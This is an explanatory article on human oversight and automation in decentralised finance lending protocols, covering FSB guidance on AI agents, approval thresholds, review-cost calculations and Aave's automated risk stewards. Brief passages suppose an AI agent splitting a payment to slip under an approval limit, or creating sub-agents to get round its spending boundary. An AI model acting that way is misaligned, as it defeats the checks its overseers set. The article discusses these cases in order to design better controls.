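# Hybrid governance in finance, where people keep the critical decisions and software handles the routine ones

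## Who decides what in a financial protocol

A financial protocol is a set of programs and rules through which people lend, trade, pay or hold assets. Such protocols usually run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share and can only add to. They operate through smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that run automatically when their conditions are met. The sector is usually called decentralised finance, or DeFi.

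Software does nearly all the routine work in DeFi. People write that software, set its parameters and usually keep some power to change or halt it, so several parties share authority over even a small loan. That authority consists of six decision rights: setting the rules for an action, proposing it, approving it, executing it, vetoing it and stopping it.

Werner, Perez and colleagues (2021, revised 2022) report in their survey *SoK* that the value locked in DeFi, a young sector, grew from about $700 million at the start of 2020 to more than $150 billion by April 2022, with collateralised lending the largest single use. Control over a protocol tends to move away from its founders over time. Founders begin with full control over the protocol's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its code, and sometimes share it through a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of its key holders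 have signed. They promise to give up that control later. When they do, they usually issue a governance token whose holders can vote. Those holders make up a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which decides on the protocol's rules and funds.

### One loan from deposit to liquidation

A borrower might own 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and need dollars but not want to sell. She deposits the ether as collateral in a lending protocol and borrows a stablecoin, a token designed to stay worth one dollar, from a pool funded by other users. Nobody checks her income. The pool's only protection is the requirement that her collateral be worth more than her debt.

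Before a borrower can use ether as collateral in a DAO's protocol, the token holders must vote to accept it. Werner and colleagues describe the procedure. A proposer must hold a minimum number of tokens or have other holders delegate them. The proposal is written as executable code and passes only if the votes reach a minimum, called the quorum. Many protocols add a timelock, a compulsory wait between the approval of a change and its execution. Once the rule is in force, the contract accepts every deposit that meets it, and no loan officer can refuse the borrower.

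The contract then needs a price for ether, but smart contracts cannot directly access data outside the blockchain. An oracle, a system that supplies such data, reports $3,000 per ether, so the collateral counts as $30,000. Token holders chose the oracle. Its operators have no formal right over the loan, but the price they report determines how much she may borrow and when she loses her collateral. Werner and colleagues point out that a single data provider may report a false price if that pays better than reporting the true one. Oracles that draw on many providers have to rely on incentives for honesty, since nothing on the blockchain can verify an outside price.

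The borrowing limit is 75 per cent of the collateral's value, so she can borrow up to $22,500, and she takes $21,000. The contract enforces the limit exactly, but people chose the percentage, usually through a vote of token holders. Some protocols also have a risk steward, a party or program that may change certain parameters within fixed bounds without a full vote. A steward might be allowed to lower the borrowing limit to 73 per cent in a volatile market, but not to 50.

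If the price of ether falls, liquidation protects the pool. Suppose the protocol permits it once the debt exceeds 80 per cent of the collateral's value. For a debt D, a quantity of collateral Q and a threshold t, the loan becomes open to liquidation when the price drops below

D / (t × Q) = 21,000 / (0.80 × 10) = $2,625.

This process is only partly automatic. A smart contract cannot start a transaction by itself, so protocols pay outsiders, known as keepers, to start them. Keepers called liquidators handle failing loans by repaying the debt and taking collateral at a discount. If ether is priced at $2,600 and the discount is 5 per cent, a liquidator who repays the full $21,000 receives ether worth about $22,105, a gain of $1,105 before transaction fees. The borrower keeps the remaining ether, worth about $3,895. Liquidators, who act for profit, decide whether to liquidate a loan once the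 code allows it.

The liquidation threshold t and the discount d also determine how far the price can fall, once liquidation begins, before liquidators start to leave debts unpaid. Liquidators can recover the whole debt at the full discount only while the price P satisfies P × Q × (1 − d) ≥ D. The lowest such price, divided by the price at which liquidation begins, is t / (1 − d), which is the same for every borrower. With a threshold of 80 per cent and a discount of 5 per cent, this ratio is about 0.84, so the price can fall a further 16 per cent or so. With a threshold of 90 per cent, it could fall only about 5 per cent. A vote to change the threshold therefore changes how sudden a crash the pool can absorb.

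In an ordinary loan nobody uses the rights to veto and to stop. A veto cancels a change after its approval, typically during the timelock. An emergency stop pauses or restricts the protocol at once. Protocols differ in how they assign the six rights, but a common pattern looks like this:

| Decision right | Usual holder | In the ether loan |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rules | Token holders; founders or a multisig in a young protocol | Choosing the oracle and the range within which the steward may act |
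| Propose | Token holders above a threshold; risk specialists | Drafting a cut in the borrowing limit to 60 per cent |
| Approve | Token holders by vote; a risk steward within its limits | Voting for 60 per cent; the steward's move to 73 |
| Execute | Contract code, once a user or keeper starts the transaction | Paying out the $21,000; transferring collateral to the liquidator |
| Veto | Often a multisig, during the timelock | Cancelling the new limit before it takes effect |
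| Stop | A multisig or an automatic trigger | Pausing new loans when the oracle fails |

### Three kinds of automation

People often call all the software in such an arrangement AI, which hides differences that matter for oversight. The liquidation test is a fixed contract rule that does a multiplication and a comparison, and the same inputs always give the same result. The threshold may be badly chosen, and a false price will trigger the rule as readily as a true one, but anyone can work out in advance what it will do. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation draft from June 2026, gives a useful definition in its glossary: an AI system is one that infers from its inputs how to generate its outputs. The liquidation rule doesn't infer anything, so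 it isn't AI under this definition.

Statistical and simulation models help people choose the numbers. To test the 80 per cent threshold, an analyst can simulate thousands of price paths for ether and the responses of borrowers and liquidators, count the runs that leave the pool with unpaid debts, and repeat the exercise at 78 and 82 per cent. The result is a recommendation, which takes effect only if somebody with the right to approve it does so, or if a protocol lets the model act as a risk steward. Some of these models learn from data and meet the FSB's definition of AI. Others only calculate from assumptions an analyst entered, and these simpler models can be better. The same draft describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, found that it did not consistently outperform the existing non-AI model, and kept the old one.

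An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out a sequence of actions with software tools. An agent assigned to protect the ether loan might read the news, check the price, decide to repay part of the debt and send the transaction. Given the same inputs again, it might choose different steps. In its draft, the FSB warned that such an agent could duplicate tasks, do them in the wrong order or try to work outside its assigned range. It also suggested that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB dropped that idea from its final guidance in October 2026 and now asks firms to recognise that agents do not reason like humans. The word "agent" can be confusing because Werner and colleagues use it for any party to a protocol, human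 or not.

Every deployed lending protocol runs fixed rules, and the loan above depends on them. Models that propose parameters mostly run off the blockchain, so the ledger records the resulting change but not the calculation behind it. There is little evidence that AI agents that govern have been deployed. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose current version has data to 1 September 2026, classified 855 crypto projects with tokens in AI categories. Of these, 750 had a usable description, 91 mentioned governance, voting or the like, and 44 did so in a sentence that also named an agent. Shen's team read all 44 and found that in 23 the token only gave its holders a vote, 11 concerned rules that people impose on agents, and 10 described agents that take part in governance themselves, for instance as voting delegates.

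Those ten projects had a combined market value of $1.39 billion, nearly all of it from one general-purpose blockchain, Internet Computer. The other nine were worth $50 million in total, out of $15.46 billion for all the classified projects. Shen and colleagues also found no project that reports using agents in production to check that a passed proposal took effect, and they could not verify any deployment of agents that recommend changes to the voting rules.

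The count of ten relies on projects' own descriptions, so it may well be too high. It could also be too low, because the sample would probably miss a lending protocol that used an agent internally without marketing itself as an AI project. The survey does show that most products with "AI" and "governance" in their description offer something else. Agents are far more common on the customer's side, where 185 of the projects fall into a category for automated trading and portfolio management. Such an agent could be the borrower or the liquidator in the example and have no say over the rules. Similarly, the FSB reports that banks use AI widely in fraud detection, credit risk and internal controls, but adopt it more cautiously for core financial decisions in the front office.

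### Forms of human oversight

The FSB draft distinguishes several forms of human oversight, mainly by when a person steps in. It covers AI in financial institutions, but its terms apply just as well to fixed code.

With a "human in the loop", a person approves every decision. The FSB considers this suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. A DAO that votes on each new type of collateral works this way. The requirement can also cover only part of what a system does. Under the final guidance, CNA reports, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

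A "human on the loop" intervenes periodically or only when necessary. The system handles routine cases and passes unusual ones to a person, a step known as escalation. Shankar S, who responded to the consultation as an individual, objected that in the draft's examples the signal to escalate often comes from the system under supervision, such as a low confidence score that the AI gives its own output. The same objection applies to lending protocols. If the risk team's alerts use the same oracle as the liquidations, a false price that looks normal will cause borrowers to be liquidated without triggering an alert.

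People can also set the limits within which software makes decisions, without taking part in each decision. The FSB calls this "human in command" and has highly autonomous systems in mind, but token holders do the same thing when they set a risk steward's range. A "kill switch" lets people halt a system or constrain it. For example, a protocol that blocks new loans but still lets borrowers repay has used a partial kill switch.

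The draft lists two further forms. "AI in the loop" means that software assists the human overseers, for example by raising alerts for them to answer. "Contestability" means that people can appeal against decisions that affect them. DeFi differs most from banking on this point. A bank can let a customer challenge an AI-enabled refusal of credit, but a borrower whose ether has gone to a liquidator normally has no one to appeal to and can at most hope that the token holders vote to compensate her.

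None of these forms achieves much if it exists only in a protocol's written rules. The FSB counts oversight as meaningful only if people have the ability, the authority and the incentive to intervene. A protocol could fall short on any of these. For example, a multisig signer may have authority over a transaction he cannot read, and someone who holds only a few tokens may understand a proposal but have no reason to spend time on it.

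### Why protocols mix code and people

The ether loan shows why protocols do not put liquidations to a vote. Votes take days and few people take part, while a 16 per cent cushion can disappear in an afternoon. Fixed rules also meant that the borrower knew from the start that her loan could be liquidated at $2,625, and she did not have to worry that a committee would favour its friends.

Somebody needs the authority to act when a protocol's rules give the wrong answer, because code acts immediately but handles only the situations its developers foresaw. Suppose the company behind a stablecoin stops redeeming it for dollars, but the oracle keeps reporting a price of one dollar because hardly anyone is trading. Every check in the contract passes, and the protocol keeps lending good assets against bad collateral. Developers also cannot foresee everything that other people's contracts will do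 with theirs. Werner and colleagues describe the space of possible interactions between smart contracts as vast, and note that many protocols have suffered serious exploits after passing an audit.

In DeFi's ideal form, according to Werner and colleagues, participants have full control over their funds at any time. A multisig that can freeze withdrawals takes some of that control away, and a thief who steals enough of its keys gains the same power. A protocol could avoid this by giving people no powers at all, but then every mistake in the code would be permanent.

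Most designs fall somewhere in between, and the compromise can be awkward. A timelock gives users a few days to withdraw before a bad change takes effect, but it also delays urgent repairs by just as long. That delay is a major reason to give someone an emergency stop.

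## How a decision is classed as critical

In hybrid governance, a decision is critical if software may not act on it until a person has approved it. The firm or protocol defines these decisions well before they come up, usually through a limit in code or a list in a policy document. Requiring approval for too few decisions lets software do serious damage alone, but if too many need approval, people spend their days approving harmless payments and may stop looking closely at any of them.

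### Six criteria and four actions

Six considerations come up repeatedly: the value at risk, whether anyone can reverse the action, how many people it affects, how new it is, how uncertain its result is, and whether it changes the system's own rules. For example, a hypothetical lending protocol with $500 million of loans outstanding might pay a contractor $200, raise the interest rate on its loans by 0.1 percentage points, accept a new token as collateral for up to $20 million of loans, or upgrade the contract that holds all the collateral by replacing its code.

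A decision can be classed by its value at risk, measured as the most it could cost before somebody can undo it. This is a better measure than the amount of money the decision moves. An upgrade to a contract's code moves no money when it takes effect, but a fault in the new code could lose everything in the contract. Mistakenly raising the interest rate by 0.1 percentage points on $500 million of loans would cost borrowers $500,000 a year, or about $1,400 a day. If the mistake lasted a week, they would pay less than $10,000 extra, most of which would go to depositors.

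Reversibility matters mainly because it determines how long a loss can grow, and it is a poor test by itself. Hardly any payment on a blockchain can be reversed, so a protocol that sent every irreversible action to a person would send the $200 payment too. Accepting the new collateral token is only partly reversible, because the protocol can stop new loans against it at once but can't get back what it has already lent if the token collapses.

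The number of people affected can also mislead. The rate change affects every borrower, but the woman who borrowed $21,000 against her ether would pay about six cents more a day. The number should count for more when the people who would lose have no say in the decision, because their losses may not appear in the accounts of whoever sets the limits.

Novelty and uncertainty often go together, but they are different. A first payment of $50 to a new supplier is novel, but the most it can lose is $50. Selling $30 million of seized ether in an afternoon is a familiar operation with a very uncertain result, because the sale pushes the price down. A new collateral token is both novel and uncertain. It may never have been through a crash, so an analyst who simulates one has to assume the token will behave like some other token.

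A decision that affects the system's own rules should be classed as critical whatever the other criteria suggest, because those criteria depend on the existing limits, which an upgrade can remove. This includes changes that look clerical. For example, software has no real limit if it can, by itself, raise an agent's limit for unapproved payments from $25,000 to $1 million, even though that change moves no money, affects no customer and takes a minute to reverse.

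| Action | Most it could cost | Can anyone undo it? | Novelty and uncertainty | Changes the rules? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 payment | $200 | No | Low | No | Automatic |
| Rate change of 0.1 points | About $1,400 a day | Yes, for the future | Low in a calm market | Only a number within them | Automatic within limits |
| New collateral token | $20 million | Only for new loans | High | Adds to them | Full approval |
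| Contract upgrade | Everything in the contract | Only if the new code allows it | High | Yes | Full approval and a waiting period |

### The FSB's draft and the industry's objections

Financial supervisors use similar criteria but have mostly left firms to judge which decisions are critical. Under Sound Practice 10, one of twelve in the Financial Stability Board's draft of 10 June 2026, firms match human oversight to the risk of each use of AI, its materiality (roughly, how much it matters to the firm, its customers or the market), and the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

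The FSB went into more detail on agents. It suggested that firms forbid some actions and require a person's approval for others, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the original task. It also suggested human approval or dual authorisation (approval by two people) for financial transactions above a value the firm chooses, especially those with customers' money. Firms could also deny agents access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute any payment an agent prepares.

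A value limit is easy to code and test. It is much harder to tell whether a step lies outside the agent's task, because that depends on how precisely somebody described the task.

It makes more sense to require human approval only for an agent's steps that have effects outside the system, such as sending money, than to require it for every step. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB noted in the draft that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. It favoured "human in command" for agents because reviewing every decision does not scale. As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 300 steps, with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of error at each. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent, and a person who spent ten minutes checking each step would need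 50 hours.

People can also reduce the burden by approving each rule and leaving software to apply it. The Asian Banker describes a case study from the draft in which people approve every fraud-detection rule before deployment. A bank may apply one such rule to a huge number of transactions, so a single approval can cover them all. But a reviewer who misses a bad rule also lets through every mistake it causes.

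The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) represents large banks and other capital-market firms through its member associations in Europe, Asia and the United States. In its response of 21 July, GFMA (2026) supported the practices in general but asked the FSB to avoid wording that might require human oversight in all cases. It argued that for low-risk and internal uses, automated controls, alerts, independent testing and comparison with other models may work as well as manual review and be easier to sustain. It also wanted the FSB to judge oversight by its effect rather than by whether a review step formally exists.

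The FSB's draft scaled its controls by materiality but did not define the term. GFMA agreed with leaving the term undefined because it thought fixed thresholds might conflict with the aim of high-level guidance. It asked the FSB to make clear that firms are best placed to develop their own methods for assessing materiality, which should consider the nature, scale and purpose of a use, its degree of autonomy and its possible effect on customers or markets. It added that a firm should not assume a process has become riskier merely because AI now supports it or has replaced the old method.

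Much of this is reasonable, since a bank gains very little by making a person approve every summary of an internal meeting. But GFMA's members would pay for any additional review, and a firm that chooses its own method can pick one that gives the result it wants. If two banks used the same agent for the same payments, one could set its limit at $10,000 and the other at $1 million, and a supervisor would have trouble showing that either had departed from the guidance.

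### What changed in the final guidance

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. The guidance keeps the draft's five factors and adds risk-based triggers for approval, according to InfoCom's Greek trade report *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). CNA reports that the FSB considers more intensive oversight critical for higher-risk uses, and that it strengthened its recommendations on agents partly in response to comments on the draft.

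Clear triggers improve on a general duty of "appropriate oversight" because an auditor can check them. If a firm's policy requires approval for every payment above $25,000, and for every first payment to a new recipient, an auditor can look in its records for each approval. But each firm still has to set its own triggers, so the guidance does little to stop two banks from setting very different limits.

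GFMA had also objected to the draft's description of agents as "synthetic employees", which the FSB has since dropped. The change is relevant to spending limits. An employer might raise a reliable employee's limit after a few years, assuming that someone who has handled ordinary invoices sensibly will also notice a strange one. An agent's record with ordinary invoices is weaker evidence of this, because agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, as the FSB now warns, and because a supplier may replace the underlying model overnight.

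A classification can go out of date even if the model stays the same. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change as they gain new tools or receive new prompts. An agent that only reads invoices might belong in the lowest class, but it belongs in a higher one once somebody connects it to the payment system. GFMA had already said that approval before deployment was not enough for such systems and asked for continuous monitoring as well. A firm would therefore do well to treat giving an agent a new tool or permission as a change to the rules that needs its own approval.

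The FSB's practices are not binding. The FSB describes them as a menu and has said that they do not establish an international standard. Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, a legal summary of the draft, still predicts that they will influence supervisors.

### Critical functions and suitable tasks

European law already defines critical functions, though for a different purpose. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, authorised crypto firms and others. Under the Act, a function is "critical or important" if its disruption would materially impair a firm's financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its services. It also qualifies if its failure or defective performance would materially impair the firm's compliance with the terms of its authorisation or with financial law. Firms must test the technology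 behind these functions at least once a year and include stricter terms in their contracts with the suppliers that support them. Mondaq lists the Act among the EU laws that the FSB's draft practices align with.

The Act classifies functions rather than the individual actions that an approval rule has to classify. A bank's payment service will normally be a critical function whether the next payment is for $5 or $5 million, but it would make no sense for a person to approve both. The definition is still useful for deciding where a firm should draw up approval rules first. It can also make a firm overconfident, because a small action elsewhere may indirectly affect a critical function. For example, a customer-service agent that changes a supplier's bank details may work outside the payment service and still determine where the next payment goes.

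Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann (2023) looked at the question from the other side in *On the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Regulations and the Impact on Financial Stability*. They asked which tasks a central bank or regulator could reasonably give to AI, and proposed six criteria:

- whether there is enough data to learn from
- whether the rules are fixed or change in response to events
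- whether people can give the system a clear objective
- whether one official could take the decision alone or it needs a committee or a wider process
- whether people can assign responsibility for misconduct and damage
- whether the consequences of a mistake are small, manageable or catastrophic

The criteria were meant for public authorities, but they transfer fairly well to a lending protocol. An interest-rate adjustment has plenty of data behind it, a fixed formula and a clear objective, such as keeping enough money in the pool for withdrawals. A new collateral token has a short history, and the protocol's token holders may disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for growth. A proposed upgrade would change the rules themselves.

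Two of these criteria, agreement on goals and responsibility, are separate from value and reversibility. An action may involve little money and be easy to undo but still be unsuitable for software because people have not agreed on what it should achieve. For example, when users lose money in an exploit, a program can calculate each loss, but people still have to decide whether careless users deserve as much compensation as careful ones. Similarly, a small expected loss is a weak reason to automate a decision if nobody would answer for the software's mistakes.

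### When a review is worth its cost

The criteria identify what matters but not where to put a limit. A simple calculation gets closer. Suppose an action is harmful with probability p and would then cause a loss L. A reviewer catches a harmful action with probability d, and each review costs c, including the cost of delay. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the harmful actions that the reviewer misses still cost p × (1 − d) × L on average, and the firm pays c every time. The review therefore pays when

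p × L > p × (1 − d) × L + c,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

The threshold is the loss at which the two sides are equal, c / (p × d).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one payment in a thousand is wrong, that a wrong payment is lost in full unless a reviewer catches it, and that reviewers catch six in ten. Each review costs $15 for ten minutes of the reviewer's time and a short delay. Review then saves more than it costs, on average, for payments above 15 / (0.001 × 0.6) = $25,000. If reviewers catch only one wrong payment in ten, the threshold rises to $150,000.

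A less reliable reviewer should therefore see fewer payments, because a review that catches few errors isn't worth its $15 cost unless the payment is very large. The firm then has no effective control over payments between $25,000 and $150,000 and needs a better one, such as an automatic check of the recipient against a list. How often reviewers catch errors has to be measured, and the result can change a sensible limit by a factor of six.

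Several of the earlier criteria also fit into the formula:

| Situation | What differs from the first example | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| First example | p = 0.1%, d = 0.6, c = $15 | $25,000 |
| Unreliable reviewer | d = 0.1 | $150,000 |
| Recipient the firm has never paid | p = 2% | $1,250 |
| Bank can recover 80% of a wrong payment | Loss is a fifth of the payment | $125,000 |
| Second reviewer who checks independently | Only errors that the first reviewer missed remain | $62,500 |
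| Second reviewer who mostly trusts the first | The same, with d = 0.1 for the second | $375,000 |

The last two rows concern dual authorisation. The first reviewer misses four in ten wrong payments, and the second can catch only those, so the threshold is 15 / (0.001 × 0.4 × 0.6), or $62,500. The FSB's draft mentions approval by one person or by two but doesn't give them separate limits. Based on this formula, a higher limit seems appropriate for the second approval. The threshold also depends heavily on how carefully the second reviewer checks. If she assumes that her colleague has checked, her signature is worth its cost only for payments above $375,000.

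Under the formula, the cost of delay is a strong reason not to review liquidations. If waiting for approval costs the pool $3,000 on a failing loan, and p and d are unchanged, the threshold for review is $5 million, far above the size of most loans.

In practice p is the hardest number to estimate. A firm might know only that it is between 0.01 and 1 per cent, which puts the threshold between $2,500 and $250,000. If both extremes are equally likely, the formula uses their average, 0.505 per cent, and the threshold is about $4,950. The higher probability accounts for almost all of the average, so uncertainty about how often things go wrong is a reason to set the threshold low, at least until the firm has better data.

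The rule also omits the cost of good actions that reviewers sometimes reject by mistake, which should be added to c. Averages are a poor guide to losses that a protocol can't survive. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $500 million has an expected cost of only $500, but most depositors would still want someone to review an upgrade with that risk.

Who bears the loss also matters. The main weakness in GFMA's case for letting firms assess materiality themselves is that a firm may count only its own losses. If it would bear a fifth of the damage from a wrong action and its customers the rest, a limit based on its own losses would be $125,000 instead of $25,000, and the firm could review too little even if it applied the formula correctly.

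### Splitting large actions into small ones

A threshold applies to one action at a time, so the simplest way around it is to split the action into smaller ones. Somebody who wants to move $100,000 past a $25,000 limit can send five payments of $20,000. A thief would do this deliberately, but a software agent might do it without any bad intent if its goal is to pay a $100,000 invoice and the system has refused the single payment.

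American banks have dealt with the same problem for decades. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers bring in $9,000 at a time. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is a crime, and banks must add together the cash transactions they know one person has made in a business day.

The review-cost rule helps explain what goes wrong when a payment is split. Reviewing one payment of $20,000 has an expected benefit of 0.001 × 0.6 × 20,000 = $12, which is less than the review's cost of $15, so five unrelated payments of that size should not be reviewed. But if the five are parts of one payment and one part is fraudulent, they all are. The loss at stake is then $100,000, the expected benefit of a single review is $60, and the payment should go to a person.

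The usual remedy is a cumulative limit on everything an account sends, to all recipients combined, over a period. A separate limit for each recipient gives little protection on a blockchain, where anyone can create new addresses at almost no cost. A daily limit of $100,000 would still let a thief take nearly $3 million in 30 days without triggering a review, so it helps to add a monthly limit.

Cumulative limits also stop a lot of legitimate business. A firm that pays 200 employees $4,000 each on one day would exceed the daily limit after 25 payments. It can ask a person to approve the whole payroll in advance, but then a thief only has to add a name to the list to get paid. Parameter changes need cumulative limits too. A risk steward who may move a borrowing limit by two points a week can move it by 20 points in ten weeks, so whoever sets the steward's bounds should check the worst value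 those bounds allow.

### Safe steps that combine badly

Harmless actions can also be dangerous in combination, even if each is well below any sensible limit. Ramasamy, who responded to the FSB's consultation as an individual, pointed out that a chain of low-risk AI components can produce a high-risk action. He proposed that firms assess what the whole system can do instead of rating each component by itself.

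The earlier ether market example shows how this can happen in a lending protocol. Suppose one team wants to raise the liquidation threshold from 80 to 90 per cent. The pool could then absorb a further price fall of about 5 per cent, down from about 16. The team may reasonably accept that smaller cushion when there is only $1 million of ether loans. Another team wants to raise the cap on those loans from $1 million to $50 million, which may also be reasonable with a cushion of 16 per cent. If both changes pass in the same week, the protocol can have $50 million of ether loans with a cushion of about 5 per cent, although nobody has approved that combination.

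Checking every combination of permitted actions quickly becomes impractical. Twenty actions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even before counting the different orders they can occur in. Limiting the result usually takes less work. For example, the protocol could require approval for any change that pushes the estimated loss in a 15 per cent crash above $1 million, regardless of which parameters the change affects. But somebody has to build and maintain the estimate, and any error in it affects every decision that depends on it.

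Ramasamy's own remedy is an "action authority envelope", a boundary that the software enforces. An agent may act freely inside it and needs a person's approval to go beyond it. Any further agents that it creates would have to inherit the same boundary, because otherwise an agent could get around its limit by delegating. The limit also has to apply to the agents' combined spending. If an agent with a limit of $25,000 creates ten others and each inherits a separate limit of $25,000, those ten can spend $250,000 in total. A shared limit prevents this, but it requires every agent to check a common record before spending anything.

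### Routine changes in a crisis

A decision that is routine in a calm market can become critical in a crisis. Lowering the liquidation threshold by a few points is often a routine precaution. Lowering it from 80 to 75 per cent raises the price at which the $21,000 loan against 10 ether can be liquidated from $2,625 to $2,800. If ether is at $3,000, the borrower has time to add collateral or repay some of the debt. If it is at $2,750 and falling, the same change immediately exposes her loan and many others to liquidation, and the sale of their collateral can push the price down further.

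One remedy is to reclassify actions when markets are under stress. The FSB's draft included performance measures that would trigger a move from one form of human oversight to another, and a protocol could use market data in the same way. It might require approval for more changes whenever two oracles disagree by more than 2 per cent or the price of ether has fallen by 10 per cent in a day. Comparing oracles helps with the problem that Shankar S raised about alerts that come from the system being supervised, provided that the oracles use different sources.

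Under the formula, a crisis doesn't always mean that people should review much more. Suppose the chance that an action is harmful rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent. If nothing else changed, the threshold would fall from $25,000 to $1,250. But delay also becomes more expensive in a crisis, and if the cost of a review rises from $15 to $300, the threshold returns to $25,000. If reviewers are also in a hurry and catch only three harmful actions in ten instead of six, it rises to $50,000.

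Stricter rules can also give reviewers too much work. A firm might have 20 payments a day above $25,000 and 400 above $1,250. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take a little over three hours at the higher threshold and nearly 67 at the lower one. Few firms keep eight extra reviewers on standby for a bad week. Anyone who can disturb the market data could also trigger the stricter rules on purpose, to delay other people's transactions or to hide a fraudulent one in the queue.

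Many designers therefore prefer to decide in advance which actions software may take alone under stress. They let it take actions that reduce risk, such as stopping new loans, and require approval for anything that increases risk. This works reasonably well as long as someone has checked whose risk each action reduces. Lowering a liquidation threshold protects depositors by selling the borrower's ether, so it should be automatic only if borrowers knew about it when they took out their loans.

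Reclassification also doesn't help with decisions that nobody proposes. In the earlier example of a stablecoin whose issuer stops redeeming it, the critical decision is whether to keep accepting it as collateral. A limit on actions can't catch this, because no single deposit is unusual. A protocol can require people to renew their approval of each collateral token at fixed intervals, and stop new loans against it if they don't. The renewals take work, and if the token holders forget one, new borrowing against that token stops even if nothing is wrong with it.

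## Automated parameter changes within fixed limits

Aave, the largest lending protocol in DeFi, has more parameters than its token holders could reasonably vote on. Chaos Labs, a risk-management firm that worked for Aave's DAO until April 2026, said the protocol had over 250 markets on 19 blockchains and hundreds of parameter updates a month. Aave therefore lets risk stewards, some of which were programs until April 2026, change many of these parameters, with a minimum wait between changes.

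### From a model to a changed parameter

Aave's stewards have a wide range. The governance proposal *Aave Generalized Risk Stewards (AGRS) activation* lists caps on deposits and loans, borrowing limits, liquidation thresholds and bonuses, and the settings of the interest-rate curve, with a minimum delay for each kind of change. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs, the firm that maintained much of Aave's code, later built a common route for the automated changes, which they set out in Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *Chaos Risk Agents*. Token holders backed it in a vote in November 2025. A change takes four steps:

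1. A model that runs off the blockchain calculates a new value and publishes it. Chaos Labs called such a model a risk oracle, although it supplies recommendations and not just data.
2. An automation service, normally Chainlink's, calls a contract known as the Agent Hub, which checks that the minimum interval has passed.
3. A small contract for that type of parameter, the risk agent, compares the new value with the current one and rejects it if the change is too large.
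4. If the value passes, the risk agent writes it into Aave.

A risk agent is a fixed contract rule, unrelated to the AI agents described earlier. Token holders keep the right to set its limits and to remove it. The model proposes changes, and the two checks replace approval. There is no timelock, so nobody has time to veto a change before it takes effect.

Chaos Labs acknowledged in its technical documentation that the arrangement requires significant trust in whoever supplies the values, and gave this as the reason for the range checks and delays. The DAO also set tighter limits on software than on people. Under Chaos Labs' *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025), the automated system could raise a market's cap by at most 30 per cent in one step, while a manual steward could double it. Only people could change the caps of markets below $5 million.

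### How far small steps can go

The *Risk Agents maintenance proposal*, which took effect on the morning of 10 March 2026, gives a good idea of the limits Aave used. It put a new agent in charge of the price caps on 14 tokens on Ethereum. It also extended an existing agent, which adjusts interest rates, to three more networks and tightened its limits on the old ones. As with any steward's limits, small permitted steps can add up:

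| Parameter | Limit on one change | Most it could rise in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Stored exchange rate in a price cap | 3% every 3 days | 34% |
| Permitted yearly growth in a price cap | 10% every 3 days | 159% |
| Steep part of the interest-rate curve, ether | 1.5 points every 8 hours | 135 points |
| Steep part of the interest-rate curve, stablecoins | 2 points every 8 hours | 180 points |

The ten steps of 3 per cent in the first row would raise the stored rate by about 34 per cent (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). After a year of such steps, the rate could be more than 35 times as high, unless another rule limited the increase.

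Step limits slow an attacker down. Somebody who took control of the model would need a month and ten changes, all recorded on a public ledger, to raise the stored rate by a third. But each change would pass the check, so people would notice the drift only if they compared the current rate with the rate from several weeks earlier.

Sky, the lending and stablecoin protocol formerly called MakerDAO, deals with drift more directly. Its bounded external access modules let an approved operator change certain interest rates without a full vote. For each rate, Sky's token holders set a minimum, a maximum and the largest change allowed at one time. The operator must also wait between changes. If a rate is 6 per cent and its permitted range is 3 to 9 per cent, an operator who raises it one percentage point at a time reaches the maximum after three changes and cannot raise it further.

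The drawback of a fixed range is that token holders have to vote again when the market moves outside it, possibly at a bad moment. A fixed range also suits an interest rate, which goes up and down, better than a number that should rise every day, like the one Aave's new agent adjusted.

### The price cap on wrapped staked ether

People who lock up ether to help run the Ethereum network earn rewards. Lido does this for its users and gives them a token called stETH. Wrapped staked ether (wstETH) is a version of stETH whose exchange rate against stETH rises as the rewards come in. On 10 March 2026, one wstETH was worth about 1.2285 stETH. Aave values wstETH collateral by multiplying this rate by the price of ether.

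An attacker who managed to inflate the exchange rate, even briefly, could borrow more than the collateral was worth and never repay. Aave guards against this with a contract called CAPO (short for Correlated Asset Price Oracle), which puts a ceiling on the rate. The DAO's second risk firm gives the formula in LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026):

cap = R + g × (t − t₀)

Here R is a stored exchange rate, t₀ is the time that rate applies to, t is the current time and g is the maximum amount the rate may grow per second. Aave uses the lower of the market rate and the cap.

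The formula calculates the ceiling by adding growth to the stored rate for the time since its timestamp, so the rate and timestamp must match. An old rate still produces a sensible ceiling if it keeps its original date, but if it is paired with a recent date, the formula adds almost no growth and the ceiling is far too low.

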